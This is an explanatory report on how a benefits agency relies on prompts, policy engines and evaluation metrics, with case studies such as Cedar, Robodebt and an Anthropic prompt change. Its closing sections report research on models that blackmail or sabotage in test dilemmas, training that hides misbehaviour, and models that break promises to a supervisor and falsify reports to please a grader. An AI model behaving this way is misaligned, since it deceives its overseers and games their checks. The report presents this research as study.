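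The second experiment is closer to the agency's work. The models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, in areas such as healthcare, social services and disaster response. The identity was that of the person asking and had no bearing on the cases. The experiment compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which equals 1 when two rankings match and -1 when one reverses the other. Four cases make six pairs, so swapping two neighbours reverses one pair and leaves five unchanged, giving a τ of (5 - 1)/6, or about 0.67. In an organ-transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the cases in second and third place depending on whether the system prompt or the user's message identified the user as Black.

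When identities were stated outright, system prompts moved the rankings further from the no-identity baseline than user messages did in every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. When identities were only hinted at, the larger models showed the opposite pattern, so the system prompt is not always the riskier place for such information. These results also come from 2024 models and may not hold for newer ones. Still, an agency might easily add a line such as "most claimants in this district are recent migrants" because it sounds helpful, and it would be wise to leave such a line out unless a rule requires it.

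### What prompts achieve reliably

In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers published between 2022 and 2025 that made claims about system-level instructions. They grouped the claims under eight goals and found both support and criticism for each.

| Goal | Findings in favour | Findings against |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with chosen values | Stating values can reduce unsafe output | Models follow predefined values more reliably than user-defined ones |
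| Accessibility | Staff can change behaviour by editing text | People who can read a prompt often cannot predict its effects |
| Adaptability | Prompts can set roles and encode an organisation's policies | Models lose track of rules in long or conflicting text |
| Performance | Specific instructions can improve accuracy | Some studies find no effect, and long prompts add cost and delay |
| Stability | Explicit priorities can keep behaviour consistent | Results change with the order and number of instructions |
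| Security | Defensive prompts block many attacks | Attackers often succeed in extracting prompts |
| Implementation | Repeated testing and automated tuning improve prompts | Tuned prompts can drift from their intended meaning |
| Auditability | Documentation lets auditors trace a prompt across decisions | Findings may not carry over to another model or wording |

The review catalogues claims and does not pool effect sizes, so an agency cannot use it to estimate how often a prompt will fail. It also gives failures in early models the same weight as failures in recent ones. It does establish that researchers have not found a goal that prompts achieve reliably across models and settings, so the agency cannot cite the literature as evidence that its own prompt works.

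Governments have sometimes treated the text of a system prompt as evidence of how a model behaves. A US executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral language models, and vendors may demonstrate neutrality by disclosing the system prompt. The later guidance provides no method for testing whether the prompt has the intended effect. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter because it gives evaluators the prompt, but it does not require a record of versions or a new evaluation when the prompt changes. *Prompt Governance?* warns that reliance on the wording can create a "false sense of control". Disclosure is still useful because auditors need to see the prompt to check whether the model follows it.

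### A length limit in Claude Code

In April 2026, a short instruction that had passed Anthropic's tests made Claude Code, the company's widely used tool for writing and editing software, worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes what happened. The tool's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy, so the company added two limits to the system prompt. The model could write no more than 25 words between tool uses, and no more than 100 in a final response unless the task required more detail.

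Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline on the chosen evaluations, and Anthropic released the instruction with the model on 16 April. Users were already complaining about quality. While investigating, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure what each contributed, a method that also works on other parts of a pipeline. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

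The instruction was one of three changes to which Anthropic traced the complaints. The other two, both dating from March, were a lower default setting for how long the model reasons and a bug that discarded its earlier reasoning. Because the changes reached different users at different times, together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic also says that the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so a test of that line alone might have missed the problem.

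We can't infer the number of wrong benefit decisions from a 3% drop on one coding evaluation, but when a pipeline is usually right, a small drop in accuracy can multiply its errors. If a new line in the agency's prompt reduced accuracy by three percentage points, monthly errors would rise from 280 to 580. An instruction to "keep the record brief" could plausibly cause such a drop if it led the model to leave out second jobs.

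The incident did not affect customers who used Anthropic's models directly through its API, including any agency that had written its own prompt there. An agency that had bought the packaged product would have had its instructions changed by someone else.

### Policy written as a prompt

The most direct evidence on what happens when a written policy is used as a prompt comes from content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a platform allows. In the older method, developers train a model on posts that people have labelled according to the platform's guidelines. With policy-as-prompt, staff put the policy into the prompt and ask a language model to apply it. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, a developer supplies a policy and the model returns a label with an explanation.

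*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the audio platform Spotify, sets out the case for writing rules into a system prompt. When a rule changes, staff can edit the prompt instead of relabelling old examples, which is often impractical, and retraining the model. If the legislature decided that lodgers' rent no longer counted as income, for example, a benefits agency could change one sentence. Policy staff and lawyers can also read a prompt, but they cannot read the internal values of a trained model.

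The model responds to the policy's wording and format as well as its meaning. Palla and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on 2,115 labelled texts from users' requests for playlists. They rewrote the policy in several styles with nearly the same content and ran each version five times. The model was most accurate with a version that used bullet points and sections, and least accurate with a wordy one. Switching between plain text and data formats such as JSON also changed accuracy.

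Two of the versions, one with altered punctuation and one with more concise phrasing, were almost equally accurate, at 0.7890 and 0.7897, but they answered some of the same requests differently. Each was wrong about 21% of the time, so they could have made nearly identical mistakes or disagreed on as many as 42% of the requests. In the claims pipeline, two prompts that each wrongly refused 180 people might refuse the same 180 or two entirely separate groups. The managers would see the same error rate in both cases, but in the second, whether 360 people were paid would depend on the choice of punctuation.

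As the researchers added facts and examples to the policy, average accuracy rose, but the effect varied by category. An agency should expect its prompt to grow as staff meet new cases, and should check whether an example that improves accuracy in one category has reduced it in another.

Human moderators also helped improve the rules they applied. Palla and colleagues describe moderators trying out draft policies on invented and borderline cases and reporting unclear wording. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) adds that moderators deliberate over hard cases, and that communities revise their norms through these discussions. Volunteers who stop applying the rules also lose the expertise they would need to improve them. Both papers raise the concern that organisations will start to write whatever rules a model handles well. A benefits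 agency might replace "regular support from relatives" with "any transfer above £50" because the model applies it more consistently. This would change who qualifies, even though nobody had decided to change it.

These losses are serious, but the old arrangement had faults too. The Dutch official who thought that students with cars could pay for their own education was also interpreting a rule. Labellers misread policies, and few people outside a moderation team could see how it resolved borderline cases. A prompt at least puts the agency's interpretation in writing, but the agency loses the people who would notice that the interpretation is wrong. It can preserve some of this check by having caseworkers decide a regular sample of difficult claims and using their reasons to revise the policy. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* goes further, arguing that models should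 only assist human decisions because a model cannot take responsibility for a decision that someone contests.

Another option is to store the policy as past decisions. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, CaseLaw, built at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu. For each new post, CaseLaw finds the 16 most similar earlier posts and chooses a label by a vote among those that are similar enough. If none is, it refers the post to a person. When the policy changes, staff relabel the affected earlier posts. The test used 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, and a policy revision changed the correct label for 10,000 of them.

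On average across four risk levels, a model with only a written policy in its prompt correctly identified 49.8% of posts before the revision and 46.1% after it. A fine-tuned model fell from 76.6% to 65.6%, and CaseLaw from 83.9% to 82.8%. The prompted model lost less accuracy than the fine-tuned one when the policy changed, which fits the main argument for policy-as-prompt, but it was much less accurate throughout. Lu and colleagues tested their own design against a mid-sized model on one contentious subject, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. CaseLaw also needs a large library of correctly labelled cases, so the agency would again face the labelling problems that prompts seemed to avoid.

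### Controls on prompt changes

The agency needs to know which prompt produced each decision. Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a history of every change to a prompt's wording or format and the reason for it. They worry that documenting every minor edit would be a burden, but software can save each version automatically, and staff need only add a sentence of explanation. If each claim's file also records the prompt and model versions, the agency can find the people affected by a mistake. A faulty prompt that ran for four days, as Anthropic's did, would be used on about 1,300 claims.

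Each change to a prompt should also need approval from a named engineer and a named member of the policy staff. Engineers who tidy a prompt can alter a policy without realising it, and policy staff may not know that punctuation matters. The policy approver needs the authority to decide what the benefit rules mean. *Prompt Governance?* describes an Australian government trial of language models for assessing procurement bids, where change controls already cover prompts along with models and datasets.

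Before approving a change, the agency can run the same 500 past claims through the current prompt, the new one and several rewordings that should mean the same thing. It should run each version more than once, because Lu and colleagues note that an identical prompt can produce different verdicts on borderline cases. Staff then examine the claims whose outcome changes to see where the policy is vague or the model is sensitive to phrasing. A small team could read 40 such claims in an afternoon. To find errors that every version makes, the agency still needs claims with independently established answers.

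Even a careful test can miss something, as Anthropic's did. The company has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might make the model less capable, it will also add a waiting period and a gradual release. The agency could first send 5% of claims, or 500 a month, through the new prompt. If accuracy fell by three percentage points, the change would cause about 15 extra errors in the first month instead of 300. Staff would have to check both approvals and refusals in that group.

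None of these measures controls the provider's layer. The agency can ask in its contract for a fixed model version and advance notice of changes, and it can rerun its test claims weekly to catch unannounced changes.

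## Reliance on policy engines

Once the language model has filled in a claim's record, the decision passes to the policy engine. The agency then relies on the engine's software, the rules written for it, and the facts in the record. Engineers can now prove a good deal about the software, but proof helps less with the rules and not at all with the facts.

### How an engine decides

Cedar is an open-source policy language used in products from Amazon Web Services (AWS). *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a language for controlling access, such as who may open a shared list, but a rule about who may receive a benefit can take the same form. A request to the engine names a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource (what the action applies to) and a context, such as the time of day. In the claims pipeline, the request is for this claimant to receive payment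 on this claim, and the facts about the claim come from the model's record.

Suppose the benefit goes to households with an income of at most £1,200 a month and savings of at most £6,000, unless a partner already receives it. In Cedar, the agency could write:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"receivePayment", resource)
when { resource.monthlyIncome <= 1200 && resource.savings <= 6000 };

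forbid (principal, action == Action::"receivePayment", resource)
when { resource.partnerPaid };
```

The engine tests each rule against the request, and the result is true, false or an error. If any forbid rule is true, the engine denies the request. Otherwise, it allows the request if at least one permit rule is true and denies it by default if none is.

For a claim with an income of £1,150, savings of £2,000 and no payment to a partner, the permit rule is true and the forbid rule is false, so the engine allows payment. If a partner were already receiving the benefit, both rules would be true and the forbid rule would override the permit rule. If the income were instead £1,250, neither rule would be true and the engine would refuse payment by default.

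According to Cedar's documentation, the engine also lists the rules that determined its decision, but this list is empty for a default refusal. The agency would therefore have no rule to cite in its letter to the claimant with £1,250. To cite one, it would have to write a separate forbid rule for each ground of refusal, such as income above the limit.

Missing facts cause a less obvious problem, because Cedar skips any rule that produces an error. If the model leaves out the savings figure, Cedar skips the permit rule and the claimant is refused. If the model leaves out the entry about the partner, Cedar skips the forbid rule and the agency pays. Cedar's designers considered denying every request that produced an error, but then one faulty rule added to a hundred working ones could have blocked every request. An application can inspect the errors and decide differently, and a benefits agency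 would be wise to hold any claim that produces one.

Other engines handle the default differently. The engine in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) lets the deployer choose what happens when no rule applies. A wrong assumption about the default can do a lot of damage. In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) tried a prototype on Cedar's example policies and found that it allowed anything no rule denied, which would have inverted every authorization policy.

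### What can be proved

Cutler and colleagues wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. They proved that a true forbid rule always leads to a denial, that a request is denied unless some permit rule is true, and that rules which pass Cedar's validator will not produce certain errors when the data has the expected form. Writing the proofs exposed several bugs. Organisations run a separate program, which the developers check by giving it and the Lean model the same randomly generated inputs and comparing the results. The evidence for the running software is therefore extensive testing against a proved model, which is much better than what an agency is likely to have for any other part of its pipeline.

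Some tools also include a validator that checks the rules against a schema, which lists the facts a request may contain and their types. The validator catches errors such as a misspelled name or an attempt to add a number to a date. It also flags a rule that uses an optional fact without checking that the fact is present. An engineer can fix this by changing the forbid rule to apply only if the entry about the partner exists and is true. The rule then passes, but the engineer has also decided that a blank entry means the payment is not to a partner.

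Another tool compares two versions of the rules across every possible request and, if they differ, returns an example. Suppose an engineer tidying the code changes "at most 1,200" to "less than 1,200". The tool would return a claim with an income of exactly £1,200, whereas a test on 500 old claims might not include one. Cutler and colleagues report that answering such questions about their example policies took 75 milliseconds on average. However, the tool can't determine which version is right, because that depends on the law.

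Cedar's security guide says that Cedar is responsible for evaluating the rules correctly, while its users are responsible for writing rules that mean what they intend. Palumbo and colleagues also state explicitly that their engine's guarantee assumes that the policy represents the user's intentions and that the facts supplied to the engine are true.

### Correct rules and wrong facts

Suppose the claimant with a recorded income of £1,150 also receives £300 a month from a lodger, which the model left out. The true income is £1,450, but the engine allows payment. Another claimant earns £1,100, and the model counts a £200 birthday present as income, so the engine refuses a household that qualifies. Every property that Cutler and colleagues proved still holds in both cases.

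If the agency's rules match its policy exactly, wrong records cause all 280 of the pipeline's monthly errors, so a more rigorous engine would not prevent any of them.

Many wrong records still lead to the right decision. Suppose the model overstates income by £50 on 1,000 claims from people who qualify, and 60 of them have a true income less than £50 below the limit. Those 60 are wrongly refused, while the other 940 get the right decision from a wrong record. If the legislature lowered the limit, the same error would cause different people to be wrongly refused. An agency that checks only decisions will miss the errors in those 940 records, so it should also compare a sample of records with the original documents.

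Much of the work of establishing facts happens outside the engine. Cedar's rules can compare numbers but cannot add up a list of payslips, so the language model or some other program has to supply the total, and none of the proofs apply to that program.

The same weakness affects AI agents, models that carry out tasks by calling other software. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that rules can refer to the details an agent enters when it calls a tool. A rule that caps refunds at £500 works well because the amount in the request is the amount that gets paid. A rule that allows a refund only if the customer has returned the goods depends on the agent reporting the return accurately, unless the engine gets that information from the warehouse. The claims agency could similarly compare the model's income figure with an employer's payroll data and hold any claim where the two disagree.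 It would then depend on the payroll data too, but an error would go unnoticed only if it appeared in both places.

### Colorado and Robodebt

The best-documented failures of coded rules are older than language models. Citron's 2008 law article *Technological Due Process* reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer using income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another denied it to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". Some rules wrongly granted benefits; one, for example, gave food stamps to college students who did not work the required 20 hours a week.

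Colorado's benefits system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. Newspapers reported the problem with the cancer rule in 2005, but the state did not correct it until 2007. In the meantime, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get the right result, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. The false entries kept some people's benefits going, but nobody should later use those records as training data. Citron calls Colorado a worst case, but warns that subtler distortions could be more dangerous because fewer people would notice them. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) adds that programmers put such errors into benefits systems more often through mistake or inattention than on purpose.

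In Australia's robodebt scheme, the code worked as its designers intended. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the system took yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly across every fortnight.

For example, suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in all, and claimed benefits in the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar above A$300 (an invented rate), the student would appear to have been overpaid A$350 in each of the 13 fortnights, a debt of A$4,550. The division is correct, but the student owes nothing because they had no income in the fortnights when they claimed benefits. An expert who reported to the official inquiry writes in Austaxpolicy that students were especially unlikely to fit the assumption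 of stable earnings, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law on calculating income. According to the legal magazine LSJ, the commission's report notes that staff had previously used averaging "relatively seldom, usually by agreement". The scheme made this occasional estimate the standard method. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) says that the government wrongly recovered money from 381,000 people, and that the commission heard of officials ignoring advice about the scheme's legality.

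The two cases call for different checks. In Colorado, comparing the code with the benefit rules could have found the errors. In Australia, comparing the code with its specification would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in the specification, which conflicted with the statute. Someone had to compare the specification with the law, and senior officials had to heed the findings. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies document the basis for their assumptions when they develop such schemes, and that the government make the business rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts.

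### Translation by language models

Agencies can now have a language model write the rules. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, mentions a US state agency that claims its AI system taught itself all of the state's eligibility rules. If those rules exist only inside the model, nobody can check them line by line. Having the model translate the written policy into code is safer, because people and software can inspect the code before it processes any claims.

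Recent systems generate policy rules and then check them. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a method in which a model writes Cedar rules from a policy document, ordinary software checks them for syntax errors and contradictions, and a second model judges whether they match the text. The first model then revises the rules. The paper reports a test on an 88-rule policy for AI agents that handle medical records. The automated method covered more of those rules than the 23 that earlier researchers had coded by hand.

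However, the main measure was how often the rules blocked an agent. With the benchmark's standard tools and ordinary tasks, the rules blocked all 89 runs in which the agent tried to write data. Some or all of those blocks may have been right, since the policy required steps such as confirmation before writing. But rules that blocked everything would have scored just as well on this measure.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome et al., 2026) fixes the meaning of the policy before a model writes any rules. A model first proposes the list of facts that the rules may use, works out which requests each sentence of the policy governs, and then turns each sentence into a short condition. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves each piece. The software uses the approved pieces to calculate which requests the final rules must allow and which they must not. A model then writes the rules, and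 Cedar's tools check them against this target. If the rules are too permissive or too strict, the model receives an example of the problem and tries again.

AutoCedar's rules allowed exactly the same requests as an independently prepared reference in 178 of 200 test cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the rules directly. Three AutoCedar runs did not finish. The other 19 mismatches show that rules can pass all of AutoCedar's checks and still be wrong if the reviewer has approved a wrong target. In 17 of them, the target required the rules to allow something that the reference prohibited.

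The choice of recorded facts can also build in a misreading that no later check will catch. In one of AutoCedar's examples, a musician uses an app to share an album with her band. If the app records only that a user is a "band member", a rule that admits band members will admit the members of every band. A benefits system that recorded only that someone was a "carer" could make the same mistake about whom they care for. AutoCedar's test policies were clearer than most real ones because a model wrote them from structured specifications. The experiments also did not evaluate the version in which people do the reviewing.

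*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) restricts the model's role further. For each sentence of the policy, the model fills in a fixed template that records who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under what condition. A compiler with no language model turns the templates into rules. Other software then translates each rule back into English, and a model judges whether the original sentence states it. A few fixed checks look for omissions, and a person reviews anything the model or the checks flag.

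The researchers tested the system on 714 sentences from documents about health records, course registration and a conference system. They judged 95.7% of the translations faithful, counting those with minor problems, and found no problems in 77.0%. The checks sent 75 sentences to a person, including 26 of the 31 whose translations had real errors. Three of the five faulty translations that the checks missed had left out a condition. The researchers graded the translations themselves, with a model's help, but without knowing which system had produced each one.

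If reviewers corrected every flagged error, about 0.7% of sentences would still be wrong. A benefits manual with 2,000 such sentences would then contain about 14 wrong rules, each of which would apply to every claim it covered. Welfare law is probably harder to translate than these documents, so the real number could be higher.

A policy engine can misapply correctly translated rules if it cannot check all their conditions. Habib and colleagues loaded their rules into NIST's Policy Machine, which cannot check conditions such as "after registration closes". The first export therefore granted conditional permissions at all times, and 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%) gave more access than the policy stated. The engine still gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests, because the researchers had derived those answers from the compiled rules rather than the original text. An agency that tests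 its engine this way can check only whether the engine applies the compiled rules, not whether those rules match the original policy.

The researchers recommend a stricter export, which leaves out conditional permissions and lists them for another program to handle. With this export, the engine denied 23 requests it had previously granted. This is sensible for access to medical records, where denial is usually the safer mistake. It would be harder for a benefits agency to adopt. If disabled claimants qualify at a higher income under certain conditions, and the export left out that permission, the engine would refuse them all until someone built the other program.

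### Thresholds and exceptions

A statute seldom settles every detail that code must specify. Suppose the law sets the income limit for a benefit at £1,200 a month, and a claimant earns £1,120 every four weeks. An engineer who treats four weeks as a month will write code that pays the claim. One who notices that there are 13 such payments in a year will calculate an annual income of £14,560, or £1,213 a month, and write code that refuses it. Either engineer could reasonably see this choice as a technical detail, even though it determines whether the claimant is paid.

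Engineers make similar choices about rounding, the meaning of blank entries and how near the limit a claim must be before a person reviews it. If the agency sent every claim with a recorded income between £1,150 and £1,250 to a caseworker, and 6% of claims fell in that range, staff would have 600 more claims a month to review. At 15 minutes each, that is 150 hours of work. The managers who set the agency's budget and policy, rather than the engineers, should decide whether the reviews would prevent enough errors to justify that time.

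Automated systems can easily omit exceptions because ordinary cases work without them. Citron describes systems that handled claims from medical providers under a rule that generally covered ten services. If a provider billed for twelve, the software paid for ten without checking whether exceptional circumstances justified the other two, and the provider had to ask for a review. In 2005, the fixed list of applicant statuses on Florida's online benefits form had no option for a relative applying on behalf of a child, so these families could not apply, although state law entitled them to. Correct rules for deciding claims would not have prevented this, because the form blocked the families before those rules were applied.

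The rule language can also limit what a policy can include. Chernov tried to express 49 published policies for managing computer systems in a simple language that compared one fact with one value, and could express only three. Many real policies apply to every item in a collection, as a benefit rule might apply to every adult in a household. Adding support for such policies raised the number to 28. When a policy does not fit, people can extend the language, leave the case to a person or simplify the policy. Citron reports that in Massachusetts, IT specialists talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

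Florida's system also shows how to keep human judgement in an automated process. State rules allowed cash assistance to continue past its time limit in cases of "hardship". A caseworker interviewed the applicant by telephone, decided whether the circumstances counted as hardship and entered the answer for the software to use. The claims agency could treat "regular support from relatives" the same way, with a caseworker deciding the unclear cases and the engine applying the result.

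For the remaining choices, engineers should give policy staff a plain list of every number, conversion, default and exception in the code, with the legal source for each. Somebody made up the entries that have no source, and a person with authority over the policy needs to approve or change them. Caseworkers can then write test claims from the law, without looking at the code, including claims just above and just below each limit and at least one for every exception. A caseworker who has dealt with people paid every four weeks would probably include a claim from someone paid that way.

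## Reliance on evaluation metrics

The evaluation metrics that managers use to judge a pipeline are trust dependencies too. A poor metric can lead managers to choose the worse of two pipelines, and staff will miss any fault that does not lower the score. Earlier safeguards also rely on metrics, since an agency approves a change to a prompt or rule only if the scores remain acceptable.

### Accuracy and error rates

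Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. The hypothetical pipeline makes 280 errors in 10,000 decisions, so its accuracy is 97.2%. Yet 180 of its 1,080 refusals, one in six, are wrong. Accuracy is high partly because 90% of claimants are eligible, so software that approved everyone would be 90% accurate.

Other measures count the two kinds of error separately. They depend on which outcome is treated as "positive", which here is a refusal because the pipeline is meant to detect ineligible claims.

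| Measure | Meaning in the claims pipeline | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of eligible claims it refuses | 180 / 9,000 | 2% |
| False negative rate | Share of ineligible claims it approves | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Precision | Share of refusals that are correct | 900 / 1,080 | 83.3% |

If approvals counted as positive instead, the two error rates would swap and precision would be 98.9%. A supplier could truthfully quote either precision figure, so a buyer needs to ask which outcome counts as positive.

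Precision also depends on who applies. Suppose the number of ineligible claimants fell from 1,000 to 500 in every 10,000 and the pipeline's two error rates stayed the same. The pipeline would correctly refuse 450 claims and wrongly refuse 190, so 30% of refusals would be wrong. Accuracy would rise to 97.6%, and a manager who watched only that figure would think the pipeline had improved.

Suppose a rival pipeline wrongly refuses 40 claims a month and wrongly approves 250. It makes 290 errors, so a manager who goes by accuracy would reject it, although it wrongly refuses 140 fewer people. Whether that reduction justifies 150 more wrong approvals is a policy question. Choosing by accuracy settles the question by counting both kinds of error equally, which may not be what anyone at the agency would have chosen.

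### Differences between groups

An overall rate can hide a group that fares much worse, such as the irregularly paid claimants whom the pipeline wrongly refused 20% of the time. Staff who break the figures down by group then have to choose which rate to compare. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts the dispute over COMPAS, software used in US criminal justice to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it discriminated against Black defendants because false positive rates differed by race. The developer drew the opposite conclusion from the same data because the scores were calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same chance of reoffending in each group.

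The claims pipeline could produce the same dispute. Suppose its 10,000 claims are split equally between two districts, and more ineligible people apply in the South.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible claims | 4,800 | 4,200 |
| Ineligible claims | 200 | 800 |
| Correct refusals | 180 | 720 |
| Wrong refusals | 36 | 144 |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 |
| False positive rate | 0.75% | 3.4% |

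A refusal is equally reliable in both districts, but an eligible claimant in the South is more than four times as likely to be refused as one in the North. If the agency adjusted the pipeline to give both districts a 2% false positive rate, it would wrongly refuse 96 people in the North and 84 in the South. About 35% of refusals in the North would then be wrong, compared with 10% in the South. As long as the pipeline makes some wrong refusals and the districts differ in how many ineligible people apply, it cannot have equal precision and equal error rates in both. A benefits agency has good reason to put the false positive rate first, because it measures the risk to an eligible claimant, but the agency should also publish precision.

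### Faults in the test

All these figures assume that the answers in the test set are right, but even a carefully built test can contain many faulty questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Google researchers built from questions people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. After 251 groups of related questions had passed a check with human volunteers, a further audit led the researchers to discard 115 of them (46%) for problems such as ambiguous wording, inaccurate answers and variants that changed the task.

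Most tests probably contain a smaller share of faults than the set Kelly and colleagues used. They kept only questions that at least one model got wrong, and a question with a wrong official answer easily meets that condition. An agency that builds its test set from disputed claims could have a similar problem.

If 10 of the agency's 500 test claims are labeled with the wrong answer, a pipeline that decides every claim correctly will score 98%, and one that repeats the mistakes will score 100%. Rechecking only the claims that the pipeline appears to get wrong can raise the score but not lower it, so staff should also recheck some that it appears to get right.

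A test with correct answers can still measure something other than what its name suggests. Suppose the agency tracks wrong refusals by counting successful appeals. If 30 of the 180 wrongly refused claimants appeal and win, the measured rate of wrong refusals is 2.8%, but the true rate is 16.7%. Making appeals more difficult would lower the measured rate without reducing the number of wrong refusals.

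A bias metric can also mislead if it measures only part of a decision. In *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), language models decided whether to invest in a start-up and how much, while only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Among founders who received money, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave those from elite universities €30,435 more on average than the others. With its successor, this gap fell to €9,403, so an auditor who measured only the amounts would have reported a large improvement. But the gap in the share of founders who received anything grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Facchini does not claim that favouring elite degrees is necessarily unfair. A benefits agency that checked only the size of its awards would likewise miss disparities in whom it refused.

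### Consistency between runs

Many published scores come from one attempt at each question, although a language model can give different answers to the same input. Kelly and colleagues measured how much this variation matters. Their final test has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. They ran every question six times on each of 18 models. On their strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it gives 16 correct answers in a row, four for each question.

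The strict score is estimated from the six runs. If a model answers a question correctly in five of them, four runs picked at random will all be correct one time in three, so that question scores 83% on the usual measure and 33% on the strict one. The strict scores for the four questions are then multiplied together.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model, scored 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%. The gap between the two models grew from 6.6 percentage points to 29.4. Much of this increase is arithmetic, since one wrong answer in 16 fails the whole family. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

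The models were also less reliable with images. The top nine passed 83% to 97% of text-only families but 64% to 89% of those with images, and reading text in images was one of the weaker areas. An agency whose claimants photograph their payslips should score photographs separately from typed documents.

These percentages do not predict errors on real payslips, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly. Single human answers to the original questions were right 90.8% of the time, and nobody measured how consistent people would be over repeated attempts.

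The consistency of a pipeline's errors determines which claimants bear them. Suppose the same 9,000 eligible people claim every month and the pipeline wrongly refuses 2% of them each time. If its errors are perfectly consistent, the same 180 people go without money all year. If the errors are random, about 1,940 people are refused at least once in 12 months. The monthly score is the same in both cases, but people who are refused consistently need someone to find and correct a fault, while those refused at random could often succeed by applying again. The agency can distinguish consistent errors from random ones by running each test claim several times.

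### Training for the test

A score becomes less informative once developers train a model to raise it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic study of this problem that used fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action in 22% of runs. Training it on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate to 15% when the examples showed only the right action, and to about 3% when they also included ethical reasoning. A larger set of examples with ethical reasoning reduced it to about 1%.

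Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved results on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without substantially reducing it. They produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text by training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. The resulting model also performed best on the broader assessment, an advantage that the original test did not show.

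The experiments used older models and one company's methods, and the broader assessment covers a limited range of situations. But an agency can make the same mistake without training a model. If staff add an example to the prompt for every test claim the pipeline gets wrong, the score will rise whether or not the pipeline handles next month's claims any better. The agency needs a second set of test claims that the people who write the prompt never see.

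A more troubling possibility is that training teaches a model to aim for whatever the grader rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and software adjusts the model to earn higher scores. A model that aims for the score behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed.

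Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports, the gap between the two conditions was again much larger for the late version.

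The late version also followed the grader's supposed preferences more than the early version did, on average, in coding tests that measured only harmless matters of style. The increase was clear in some tests and doubtful in others. The researchers could not rule out that some feature of the documents affected the results. The models were also unfinished versions of an older system, so the 87% is not an estimate for any product on sale. Still, the experiment shows that an honest answer in a test can depend on what the model has learned about the grader. An agency can reduce this risk by mixing unmarked test claims into ordinary work.

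### Model judges

Checking 10,000 decisions a month at 15 minutes each would take a caseworker 2,500 hours. Organisations increasingly use a model judge instead, a language model that grades another model's output. In the claims example, a judge could reread each file and flag the decisions that appear wrong.

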